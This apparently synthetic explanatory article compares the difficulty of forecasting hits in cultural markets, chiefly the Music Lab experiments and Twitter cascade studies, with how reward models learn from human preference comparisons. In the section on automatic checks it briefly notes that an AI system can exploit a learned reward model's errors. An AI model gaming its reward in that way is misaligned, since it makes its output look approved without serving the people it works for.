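# The limits of predicting human approval: evidence from cultural markets and its meaning for reward models

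## What counts as approval, and what a reward model predicts

Film studios, record labels and publishers have long had to forecast what people will like before spending money on a film, album or book. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar forecasts by machine. They train a *reward model*, a program that estimates which of an AI system's possible answers people would prefer, and use its estimates to shape the system.

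In hindsight, a hit looks different in kind from its competitors. A blockbuster such as *Star Wars* outsells the average film by orders of magnitude (Salganik and Watts, 2009, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*). Ticket prices could explain this gap, because the best film costs about as much to see as a mediocre one, so if audiences can tell which is best, most of them will choose it. But if a hit's superiority is plain to audiences, it should also be plain to the executives who saw the project first, and they routinely miss it. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. Fox passed on *Friends*, and NBC, CBS and ABC all turned down *American Idol*, which became a huge success for Fox. Experts also back projects that fail. MCA Records spent $2.2 million producing and marketing Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies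 in its first three months.

Stories like these are weak evidence. People retell the rejection of Harry Potter because the book later succeeded, and nobody counts the manuscripts that the same publishers were right to reject. Salganik and Watts also cite an estimate that major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign. This is better evidence because it includes the failures. But a label that profits from rare, enormous hits might sensibly sign many artists it expects to lose money on.

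The screenwriter William Goldman summed up the difficulty of predicting hits in his book *Adventures in the Screen Trade* (1983): "Nobody knows anything." He went on to say that no one in the film business knows for certain what will work, and that "Every time out it's a guess—and, if you're lucky, an educated one." His claim therefore leaves room for forecasters who beat chance. The 1991 Los Angeles Times article *‘Nobody Knows Anything’; Yep, He’s Still Got That Right*, which quotes this passage, also shows that past success can be a poor guide. 20th Century Fox had a huge hit with *Home Alone*, but John Hughes's next story about a boy making trouble, *Dutch*, flopped immediately. Julia Roberts drew crowds to *Sleeping With the Enemy*, but her next film for the studio, *Dying Young*, was a major disappointment.

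Experts may fail to predict hits because buyers influence one another, rather than because the experts lack skill or data. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offer this conjecture in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, suggesting that executives may already understand both the songs and the public well enough. When people respond to each other's visible choices, a market does more than add up existing tastes, so even perfect knowledge of those tastes would not reveal the winner. Both this paper and *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) doubt that more market research would solve the problem, which the 2009 paper describes as the conventional wisdom. Social influence could also explain why hits look obvious afterwards. The more people know about each other's choices, the more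 they appear to agree, and the winner then seems to have been what everyone wanted all along.

"What people wanted" can mean several things, so if a Harry Potter fan replies that the book *was* what everyone wanted, the claim is ambiguous.

### Three meanings of approval

A *private verdict* is one person's judgement of an item after trying it, without seeing what others chose. An *average verdict* is the mean of many private verdicts in a stated population. *Popularity* is the total number of times people choose an item in a market, through actions such as downloads, ticket purchases or upvotes.

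The song "Lockdown", by a little-known band called 52metro, shows how much these can differ. It was one of 48 songs in the Music Lab, a web experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts that showed some visitors how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song and hid the counts from others.

A listener who cannot see the counts clicks on a song's title, and the song starts to play. She rates it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), then decides whether to download it. Her rating is a personal judgment, so the next listener may hate a song she loved without either of them being mistaken.

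The average verdict on a song is the mean of the stars from all such listeners. It hides the spread of opinion, since a mean of three stars can come from listeners who all find the song passable or from an even split between ones and fives. It also depends on who gave the ratings. When Salganik and Watts later offered the same 48 songs to an older and more international group, the mean rating across songs among listeners who could not see download counts was 2.55 stars, compared with 3.22 in the previous, mostly teenage group.

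Unlike ratings, downloads also depend on which songs people choose to play. Visitors had to play a song before they could download it, and they chose from the names of bands and songs alone. In the second run of the experiment, the 1,446 people who could not see counts played songs 5,643 times, or about 118 plays per song. On average, then, more than nine in ten of them never heard a given song. A song with a dull title could therefore get few downloads because few people had heard it.

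It therefore helps to separate two further quantities. The *liking rate* is the share of a song's listeners who download it. It closely follows the song's average star rating, and Salganik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the two in the first run of the experiment. *Independent popularity* is popularity among people who cannot see others' choices, and it depends on both what people click on and what they like. The 2006 paper calls this "quality". In their 2009 paper, Salganik and Watts prefer "appeal" and add that appeal is not necessarily the same as quality.

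In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Duncan Watts reports that "Lockdown" ranked 26th out of 48 songs among visitors who could not see download counts. Visitors who could see them were randomly assigned to several separate markets, each with its own running totals. The song finished first in one market and 40th in another, although the recording was identical and random assignment made the audiences alike. An executive who knew exactly how the average listener felt about "Lockdown" would still not have known which of those two ranks to forecast.

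### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers build reward models because much of what people want from an AI system can't be checked against a correct answer. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on training language models, uses two short poems about an optimistic goldfish as its opening example. No program can check which poem is better, but most readers can say which one they prefer, even if they could not write a good poem themselves. Developers therefore collect these judgements and try to learn from them.

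Collecting preference data starts with a prompt, such as a request for a poem. A language model produces two outputs, and a person says which is better. The two outputs and the label together make a *preference pair*. Collection methods differ in ways that change the data. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while the public website Chatbot Arena let visitors call a tie. Most developers then reduce each answer to "chosen" and "rejected", so strong and slight preferences get the same label in the training data.

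The label also does not always record what a person liked. OpenAI gave the raters for its InstructGPT model, released in 2022, pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Raters who follow such guidance judge privately, but they judge how well an answer meets someone else's standard. Some preference pairs involve no human taste. Lambert notes that for a mathematics problem, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as preferred.

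With enough pairs in hand, developers train the reward model. In the common design that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe, a language model turns the prompt and the output into a list of numbers, and a small final component turns that list into a single score. The training data contain choices and no correct scores, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

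P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the first goldfish poem a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The difference d is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses the first poem is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

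In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first poem and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, which widens the gap in scores between the outputs that raters chose and those they rejected. When raters disagree, the gap stops growing at a size that reflects the share who prefer each output. If 73 people in 100 prefer the first poem, a difference of about 1 gives the lowest total penalty.

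The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would leave every prediction unchanged. A score of 2 for a poem therefore cannot be compared with a score of 2 for a medical answer, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device. The score also does not represent any particular rater. Dong and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each rater gets some level of satisfaction from each output, plus random noise at the moment of choosing. Standard training then pools all the raters and fits their average choice probabilities, so disagreement between people appears only as a smaller gap between scores. When the raters worked alone, the scores reflect the approximate average judgment of the population that did the rating, as expressed through comparisons.

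The last stage needs no raters. The AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and Anthropic for its early assistants. RLHF relies more heavily on prediction than a film studio does, because the reward model's predictions repeatedly change the product, while an executive's prediction decides whether a film gets made. Lambert points out that developers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately, but then rely on it for the different job of producing a good AI system.

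### Reward models beside AI judges and automatic checks

As of late 2026, developers have several ways to score an answer, and they tend to avoid a learned reward model where a simple check will do. A program can test whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code runs correctly. Such a check takes very little computation and gives the same result every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the AI system can exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can. Often they can't, because tasks such as role-play and long-form writing have no uniquely correct answer, as *HarnessRL* (2026) observes.

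For open-ended tasks, many developers now use an AI judge, a language model that marks each answer against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the score is calculated. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the sum of their weights divided by the total of all the positive weights in the rubric. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for explaining why, and subtract 4 for an invented dosage. An answer that advises urgent care without explaining why and invents a dosage would score (5 − 4)/8, or about 0.13.

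The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in this direction. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped conventional reward models for its V4 series and trained the same network both to answer and to judge, using only a small set of human annotations.

The older kind of reward model is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, uses a Bradley–Terry reward model in its final stage but cautions that a higher score does not always mean a better response. In image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares reward models trained on roughly 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 human votes. The image models trained against them improved consistently as the number of votes grew.

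Human preference is also used to test systems that learned from something else. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model for creative writing with AI judges and no new human labels. To show that it had improved, they reported that people preferred its work to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, now sells such comparisons to businesses. According to Lambert, its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026.

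Much of AI development thus still depends on predicting what people will approve of, a kind of prediction that Goldman thought nobody in Hollywood could make with certainty. Some of what a reward model tries to predict may depend on luck as much as the final position of "Lockdown" did. But an executive choosing a film and a reward model scoring an answer may face different problems, in which case failure at one would be weak evidence about the other.

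## How a limit on prediction is measured

When a film flops, the studio's forecast may have failed for two reasons. The executives may have had poor information or used it badly, in which case better data or methods would have helped. Or the film's success may have depended partly on chance, in which case some error would have remained however well they forecast. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts the return of a comet with the roll of a die. Astronomers can keep improving their forecast of the comet, but someone who knows everything about a fair die can still only say that each face has a one-in-six chance.

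Both causes lead to the same wrong forecasts, so a list of Hollywood's mistakes cannot show which one is at work. To separate them, Martin and colleagues use a simple model in which success is a function of skill plus luck:

S = f(Q) + ε

Here S is an item's success, such as its number of downloads, and Q is its skill. The function f turns skill into expected success, and ε is luck, which averages zero and is unrelated to skill. Skill means any stable advantage, including quality, appeal and, on Twitter, a large following. Luck is whatever makes equally skilled items end up with different results.

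The model leads to a formula for the *prediction ceiling*, the best score that any forecaster could reach. The score is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. Exact forecasts earn an R² of 1, while predicting the overall average for every item earns 0. If a forecaster knows an item's skill, her best forecast is the average success of all items with that skill. Her remaining errors come from the differences among those equally skilled items, so the ceiling is:

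best possible R² = 1 − E[Var(S|Q)] / Var(S)

Var(S) is the variance of success across all items, or the average squared distance from the mean. Var(S|Q) is the variance among items with the same skill, and E denotes its average over all skill levels. The ceiling is 1 if equally skilled items always do equally well, and 0 if their success varies as much as it does across all items.

Suppose a song's score is the sum of its skill and its luck, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2. Among songs of equal skill, scores still have a variance of 1 because of luck, so even someone who knew every song's skill perfectly could explain only half of the variation. The ceiling is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

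A forecaster usually has only a rough measure of skill, such as ratings from a small panel. If the panel's error has a variance of 0.5, its ratings have a variance of 1.5, two-thirds of which comes from skill. She should expect two-thirds of any difference in ratings to reflect a difference in skill. Her forecasts account for two-thirds of the variance in skill, or about 0.67 out of a total variance of 2, so R² falls to one third. If skill, luck and error all follow bell curves, she can't do better with those ratings.

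An R² of one third is therefore ambiguous, because she would get the same score if luck played no part and her panel's error had a variance of 2.

### Forecasts before and after the first results

The ceiling also depends on when the forecast is made. An *ex-ante prediction* uses only what a forecaster could know before release. An *early-signal prediction* also uses the first part of the outcome, as when a studio estimates a film's total revenue from its opening weekend. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking".

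Peeking at early results improves a forecast because some of the luck has already happened. In the example above, suppose that half of the variance in luck comes from the first week and half from later weeks. A forecaster who sees only the first week's score, which combines skill with early luck, can account for 1.5 of the total variance of 2. Her R² is 0.75, higher than the 0.5 of someone who knows only each song's exact skill. But she can't tell how much of the leading song's score comes from skill and how much from luck.

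In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much early replies improve forecasts of a post's final likes or upvotes on the social networks Bluesky and Reddit. They trained a neural network to make some forecasts from only the post and its context, such as the time of posting, and others from early replies as well. They scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where mistaking 10 likes for 100 is about as bad as mistaking 100 for 1,000.

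| Community | R² from the post and its context | R² with early replies | Time observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.50 | 0.62 | 20 minutes |
| Reddit, r/AMA | 0.09 | 0.28 | 60 minutes |
| Reddit, r/Gaming | 0.18 | 0.39 | 90 minutes |
| Reddit, r/Futurology | 0.26 | 0.56 | 180 minutes |

The researchers excluded discussions that had ended by the time of the forecast, so the two columns of scores cover somewhat different posts. R² still rose in every community and at least doubled in three of the four.

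The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes tests in which Shulman and colleagues tried to classify items on Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter as popular or not. They balanced the samples so that guessing would be right half the time. The time an item took to reach its first five adopters alone gave more than 70% accuracy on every platform. The review concludes that predictability depends mainly on early momentum, not on the quality of the content. But better items may find their first five adopters sooner, so momentum could be partly a measure of quality.

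When people can see each other's choices, an early lead attracts more choices and becomes a better guide to the final result. Colbaugh and colleagues used this to pick winners in the ten Music Lab song markets with the strongest social influence. Their rule picks the leading song once the mean number of downloads per song is 10% above the median, a sign that a few songs are pulling ahead. They report that it identified the winning song in 90% of these markets, within roughly the first 5% of the activity. Picking one of the 48 songs at random would succeed about 2% of the time.

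The market-by-market results in Ormerod and Glass (2009), *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, are more mixed. In four of the eight strong-influence markets used to develop the rule, a song in sole lead went on to win. Those songs had 7 to 13 downloads when the rule picked them and finished with 154 to 179. In the other four, the eventual winner was tied for the lead or slightly behind, so the 90% figure probably includes near misses. The rule failed in both markets where listeners could not see download counts. This fits the idea that visible counts help an early leader stay ahead, but the leaders in those two markets had only three downloads when the rule applied, which is very little evidence.

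Colbaugh and colleagues also forecast the final market shares of the top five songs in each strong-influence market. A song's independent popularity explained less than 50% of the variation, while its market share after the first 15% of the activity explained about 80%.

Martin and colleagues distinguish between ex-ante forecasts, which predict an item's success from its properties, and early-signal forecasts, which predict its success tomorrow from its success today. A record label could use early-signal forecasts to decide which single to promote further, but not to choose which song to record, because they don't identify properties that a songwriter could put into a song.

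### Predicting retweets

Twitter was an unusually good place to test ex-ante prediction because its records include the posts that nobody shared as well as the hits. In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues tracked 74 million posts containing links, made by 1.6 million users over two months in 2009. For each post they measured the *cascade*, the chain of people who reposted the link after seeing it from someone they followed. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the person who started it, so most of the posts led to no reposts.

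The researchers used each person's first month to forecast the average size of that person's cascades in the second. Their method sorted people into groups and predicted the group's average for everyone in it. The only useful facts were how many followers a person had and how often those followers had reposted the person's links before. In the most successful group, people had more than about 1,870 followers and had averaged at least 6.2 reposts from those followers. The model predicted that each of their links would lead to about 8.7 further posts.

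The model was well *calibrated*, meaning that its predictions closely matched the average outcome in each group (R² = 0.98), but it was inaccurate about individual people (R² = 0.34). Almost everyone who started large cascades had many followers and a good record, but most people with those advantages did not start one. Bakshy and colleagues therefore advised marketers to spread their money over many people instead of trying to pick the few who would start large cascades.

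The researchers also tested whether a link's content mattered. They chose 1,000 links, taking equal numbers from ten bands of cascade size so that large cascades would be included. They then paid people on Mechanical Turk to rate how interesting each page was and how positive it made them feel, and to say whether they would share it. After they removed spam and broken links, 795 remained. More interesting pages spread further on average, but adding the ratings to the model did not improve its forecasts (R² = 0.31).

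Five years later, Martin and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data. They collected 852 million tweets, posted by 51 million people in February 2015, that linked to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Their best method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The content features included the website, the subject category, the time of posting, a spam score and a topic that software inferred from the page's title. These features gave an R² close to zero. The researchers then added the average number of retweets that up to 200 earlier tweets of the same link had received. R² still stayed below 0.05, although this average could not improve predictions for links too new to have earlier tweets.

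Facts about the author were much more useful. Basic facts, such as the number of followers and the age of the account, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the author's previous 200 tweets raised it to 0.42 for the full collection and 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data. Adding all the other features made little difference, and the author's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

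Most of the model's predictive skill therefore came from information about the account rather than the tweet. A publisher could use the result to choose which account should post a story, but a writer could learn almost nothing from it about which story to write.

### Simulating the same post many times

The best model left slightly more than half of the variation unexplained. The ideal way to find out how much of this could be luck would be to post the same tweet from the same account thousands of times under identical conditions. That is impossible on Twitter, so Martin and colleagues simulated it.

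The researchers built an artificial network of 7 million accounts, a few with enormous followings, and let items spread through it like a disease. Each person who received an item had a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbour. They defined an item's quality as the average number of new people each recipient would pass it to. They chose 10,000 starting accounts and 800 levels of quality, and ran every combination 1,000 times, for a total of 8 billion cascades. Because the 1,000 runs of a combination share the same starting account and quality, any difference among them is luck, so the formula for the ceiling applies directly.

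The ceiling on prediction was 0.93 when all items had the same quality and the forecaster knew both that quality and the starting account. This figure is for the quality levels that best matched the average size of real cascades. It is high because the accounts differed so much in reach that knowing the starting account was enough to forecast most of the variation.

The researchers then let quality vary from item to item, with a standard deviation of 15% of its mean. The forecaster still knew the exact quality of every item, yet the ceiling fell to 0.60. Greater differences in skill would raise the ceiling in the additive example, but in a spreading process the variation due to luck grows with quality. A weak item almost always dies out quickly, while a more infectious one may die out or spread very widely. A market with more of the infectious items has more large successes, and their sizes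 are hard to forecast.

Errors in measuring quality lowered the score further. In one set of simulations, R² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30% of the true value. This result applies only to a forecaster who doesn't know that the simulated items were all equally good, since one who knew could ignore the faulty measurements.

### Luck or missing information

Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained variation on Twitter comes from luck. Their main evidence is that a single rough feature did almost as well as everything else combined, which suggests that further features would add little. But all their models used the same data. If those data lacked something important, every model would stop improving at about the same point, just as an unreliable panel would hold R² at one third in a world without luck. The researchers accept that better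 features or models might still be found.

They also treat the contrast between 0.98 and 0.34 in the work of Bakshy and colleagues as a sign of inherent randomness. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster who predicts the overall average for everybody is also perfectly calibrated, and she has an R² of 0 whether or not luck plays a part. Good calibration shows that a forecaster has made sensible use of her information, but someone with more information might still do better.

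The simulation is stronger evidence because it shows that luck alone could produce a ceiling close to the observed scores. But the ceiling depends on the process the researchers chose to simulate. They left out some features of real networks, such as tight clusters of friends and people's limited attention, and expect that including them would change the numbers.

The choice of R² also matters because it squares the errors, so a few enormous hits can determine the score. R² on retweets can therefore be low even when the forecasts for most tweets are good. Suppose that 99 posts receive no retweets and one receives 1,000. A forecaster who predicts zero every time is exactly right about 99 posts, but her R² is about −0.01, slightly below the 0 she would get by predicting the average of 10 for every post. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and note that other measures, or a different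 task such as naming the most popular cascades, might reveal different limits.

Finally, their description of content was crude by the standards of 2026. A subject category and a topic drawn from the title give very little information about whether an article is funny, moving or well written. Bakshy and colleagues collected human ratings of some of these qualities, but for only 795 links. Current language models can read the text of every post, so if content matters much, recent studies should predict better.

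Some studies find more information in the content. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, compared Reddit posts that shared the same or similar YouTube videos, so that the titles were the main difference. They trained BERT, a small language model, to pick the more popular post in each pair, and it was right 74% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge without this training, did only slightly better than guessing. Sahu and colleagues found that removing the text of posts and replies raised their network's error in forecasting upvotes by 16.5%.

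The highest recent R² is 0.82, far above the 0.48 from Twitter. It comes from the best model in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (Singh, Majumdar and Kumar, 2026), which predicted a weighted total of reactions, comments and shares for 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands. However, a model given only the brand behind each post reached 0.69, so the content and timing of the post added about 0.13. The study also used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the weight of the biggest hits, and a single industry is more uniform than the whole of Twitter.

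Knowing the account helps much less when the model was not trained on that account. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) reports tests on such accounts, with R² ranging from 0.16 for shares to 0.27 for likes. Adding detailed descriptions of the videos' content to follower counts and video age raised R² by 0.06 to 0.08.

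Rare hits are also hard to pick out. Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, trained a model on the text, community and timing of Reddit posts, along with topics attracting readers on Wikipedia. They labelled 9.7% of 788,873 posts as viral because these had done unusually well for their community. The model found 53% of the viral posts in the test data, but only 32% of the posts it flagged were viral, about three times the rate expected by chance. The test was also easier than a real forecast because the researchers mixed posts from all three years into both the training and the test data.

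Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose language models are good at predicting popularity. Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*, argue that these models capture the cultural context that makes videos popular and are a powerful way to forecast popularity from written descriptions. El-amrany, Brust and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit-V*, tested language models without special training on more than 27,000 Reddit posts. Somvanshi and colleagues report that models trained for the task did better in that study. Sahu and colleagues found that their specialised network beat language models in every comparison on Bluesky, even after they trained the language models on the same kind of data. These studies all predate the strongest models of late 2026.

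The newer studies revise the finding that content adds almost nothing, but they do not replace the 0.48 figure, because they forecast different outcomes on different scales. Their highest scores still come mostly from knowing who posted. A better forecast can only show that the limit on prediction is at least as high as the score it reaches. To show that the limit is low, researchers have to release the same item several times under the same conditions and measure how much the results differ. The Music Lab did this by giving the same songs to separate markets.

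## The Music Lab experiments: the same songs in separate markets

Harry Potter was launched only once, so its sales figures can't show whether it succeeded because it was what readers wanted or because it got lucky. Salganik and Watts describe a test that would settle the question, in which history is rerun many times from the day of publication. If the book became a hit every time, its qualities would explain its success, but if it became a hit in only some reruns, chance must have played a part.

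Better sales data can't replace the reruns, because measuring luck requires comparing the sales of equally appealing books, and in a single history the main evidence of a book's appeal is its sales. Rival theories also fit the same record. In the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars (1981), small differences in quality produce large differences in success. In theories of *cumulative advantage*, early success raises the chance of later success, so a small lead can grow into a large one. Both kinds of theory predict a few huge hits and many failures, but a rerun would produce the same winners under Rosen's theory and often different ones under cumulative advantage.

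### How the experiments worked

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the rerun on a small scale. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part in the first two Music Lab experiments. Most came from Bolt, a website for American teenagers, and joined for the free music on offer from new bands.

In each experiment, the site randomly assigned 20% of visitors to an independent group, which could not see download counts, and 10% to each of eight separate markets. Every market offered the same 48 songs and started with all counts at zero. Visitors to a market saw only the downloads made there and did not know that the other markets existed.

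The songs had to be unknown so that visitors would not already know how popular they were. Salganik and colleagues drew about 200 bands at random from roughly 1,000 that paid for premium pages on the music site PureVolume. They removed any band that had toured widely or attracted many visits to its page. Of the bands they contacted, 51 agreed, and the experiment used 48 songs, the most that fitted legibly on a screen. A student radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of them. About as many participants claimed to have heard of the three leftover bands as of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented.

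The first experiment, with 7,149 people, showed the songs in a grid of three columns, in a different random order for each visitor. In the eight markets, the download count appeared beside each song. The second experiment, with 7,192 people, showed the songs in a single column. The markets had the most downloaded songs at the top, while the independent group saw the songs in random order and without counts.

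The ranked list strongly affected what people played. In the first experiment, a visitor to one of the markets had about a 20% chance of playing the currently most popular song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the second experiment, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%. In a later reanalysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they then downloaded them.

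### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Both of the researchers' measures use *market share*, a song's downloads divided by all the downloads in its market. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes:

G = (sum of |share of song i − share of song j| over all i and j) / (2 × number of songs)

It is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song out of many takes every download.

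The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the difference in its share between two markets, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight markets. The experiment's unpredictability, U, is the average of this figure over all the songs.

For example, three songs might have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one market and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in another. The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so U, their average, is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. The Gini coefficient is 0.2 in both markets because the same three shares occur in each. It doesn't reflect the change in which song won, so the researchers needed both measures.

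The independent group was a single market, but its members could not influence one another, so any random half of it could serve as a separate market. The researchers split the group of about 1,400 into halves of about 700, the size of one of the other markets, and compared the songs' shares in the two halves. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the differences. The average is above zero because two groups of 700 differ slightly by chance.

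### What happened in the markets

The table combines the original results, the winners' shares that Ormerod and Glass tabulated, and the approximate unpredictability values from Borghesi and Bouchaud's *Of Songs and Men*. The correlations come from a new analysis of the data by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

| | Experiment 1: random grid | Experiment 2: ranked list |
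|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight markets | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Winning song's share, independent group | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Winning song's share, eight markets | 5.4% to 9.7% | 12.8% to 19.3% |
| Unpredictability, independent group | about 0.0045 | about 0.0045 |
| Unpredictability, eight markets | about 0.008 | about 0.013 |
| Correlation between a song's share in the markets and in the independent group | 0.74 | 0.56 |

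Success was more unequal among songs in every market than in the independent group of the same experiment, and more unequal in every market with a ranked list than in any market with a random grid. Salganik and Watts compare the size of the second difference to the gap in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

The unpredictability values look small because the downloads are split among 48 songs, so an equal share would be only about 0.021. A value of 0.013 therefore means that a typical song's share differed between two markets by more than half of an equal share. The independent group's value of 0.0045 is close to what random sampling alone would produce with about 1,000 downloads in each half. Individual listeners may be hard to predict, but their differences mostly averaged out across 700 people judging alone.

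Showing download counts nearly doubled unpredictability in the first experiment and nearly tripled it in the second. Both increases were statistically significant, although *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2008) described the effects in the first experiment as modest. The evidence that a stronger social signal causes more unpredictability is weaker. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06). The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. Women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second, probably because the researchers recruited from different parts of Bolt.

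Songs with greater independent popularity did better on average. Independent popularity accounted for about 55% of the variation in market share in the first experiment and 31% in the second (the squares of the correlations in the table). Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The most appealing songs were the hardest to predict when success was measured by market share. A strong song might take a large part of the market or only a modest one, while a weak song got a small share everywhere. This result led Salganik and Watts to suggest that failure is easier to predict than success. When success was measured by rank, the songs in the middle were the hardest to predict, because they had similar numbers of downloads and a few more or fewer could move one of them many places. The market-share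 result should matter more to a label that earns money from each sale.

Averaging each song's rank over the eight markets in each experiment removed much of this variation. The correlation between the two experiments' average ranks was 0.93. A label could learn a great deal about a single's average performance if it could release it eight times, but it can release it only once.

Salganik and Watts also imagined an executive who has to forecast every song's share in a market with a ranked list. They measured her error by adding up the differences between predicted and actual shares. If she guesses that all 48 songs will do equally well, her average error is 0.77. If she uses the shares from the independent group, it falls to 0.65, a reduction of only 16%. The exercise uses the independent shares unchanged, so a good forecaster could probably do better. She would know that visible counts help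 leading songs gain share, and could raise her forecasts for the most appealing songs.

### The same songs with a different audience

In spring 2005, Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment with an older group, because American teenagers may be unusually ready to follow a crowd. They recruited most of the 2,930 participants by emailing people who had taken part in an earlier, unrelated online study. According to the 2008 presentation, 63% were 25 or older, compared with 10% in the second experiment. A table in the 2009 paper labels the same group "35 and older", which conflicts with the age bands published in 2006. The new participants played about twice as many songs each but downloaded 17% of what they played, down from 40%.

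Their tastes also differed. The correlation between the songs' independent popularity in the two populations was only 0.37. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier markets that had a ranked list. With the older audience, it came fifth in one market and sixth in the other.

Visible counts again increased both inequality and unpredictability, which is good evidence that the effect is not confined to teenagers. The markets were about as unequal as before, but unpredictability seemed lower than in the second experiment. The researchers suspect that this was because people played more songs, so good ones were less likely to be missed. But the replication had only two markets with visible counts, and therefore only one pair to compare, so it is poor evidence about the size of the effect.

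The new data also allowed a test of whether a song's success in one market predicts its success in another. Success in one of the new markets reduced the error in forecasting an earlier market by just 2%. Forecasting in the other direction was 3% worse than guessing that all songs would do equally well. For the older audience, the shares from its own independent group reduced the error by 38%. These figures suggest that an executive deciding whether to import a foreign hit would learn more from letting a local audience judge it privately than from its success abroad. Salganik and Watts call the comparison only suggestive because they did not design the experiments to answer this question.

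Hashemi and colleagues have since repeated the design with 13 language models in place of people. They gave each model thousands of invented listener profiles and 48 newly generated songs, which it judged by title and lyrics. For every model, separate markets differed more when earlier recommendations were visible, even when the songs appeared in random order. The more capable models were generally less affected. Letting each simulated listener consider 12 songs instead of four reduced unpredictability slightly, which fits the suspicion about the older human audience.

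### How far the limit is inherent

Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent in the process, so knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. The experiments' design supports this conclusion for predictions made before the markets open. Everything a forecaster could have known beforehand was the same for all eight markets, so she would have had to make the same forecast for each. Because the markets ended differently, that forecast could not have been right for all of them. The size of this limit depends on several features of these markets.

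The markets were small. A market in the second experiment had about 700 people and 1,000 downloads, an average of 21 downloads per song, so a single participant could have a large effect. In one market of the first experiment, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, and inequality fell sharply. The effect faded only after many more people had taken part. Salganik and Watts note that inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end, and they doubt that running the experiments for longer would have changed much.

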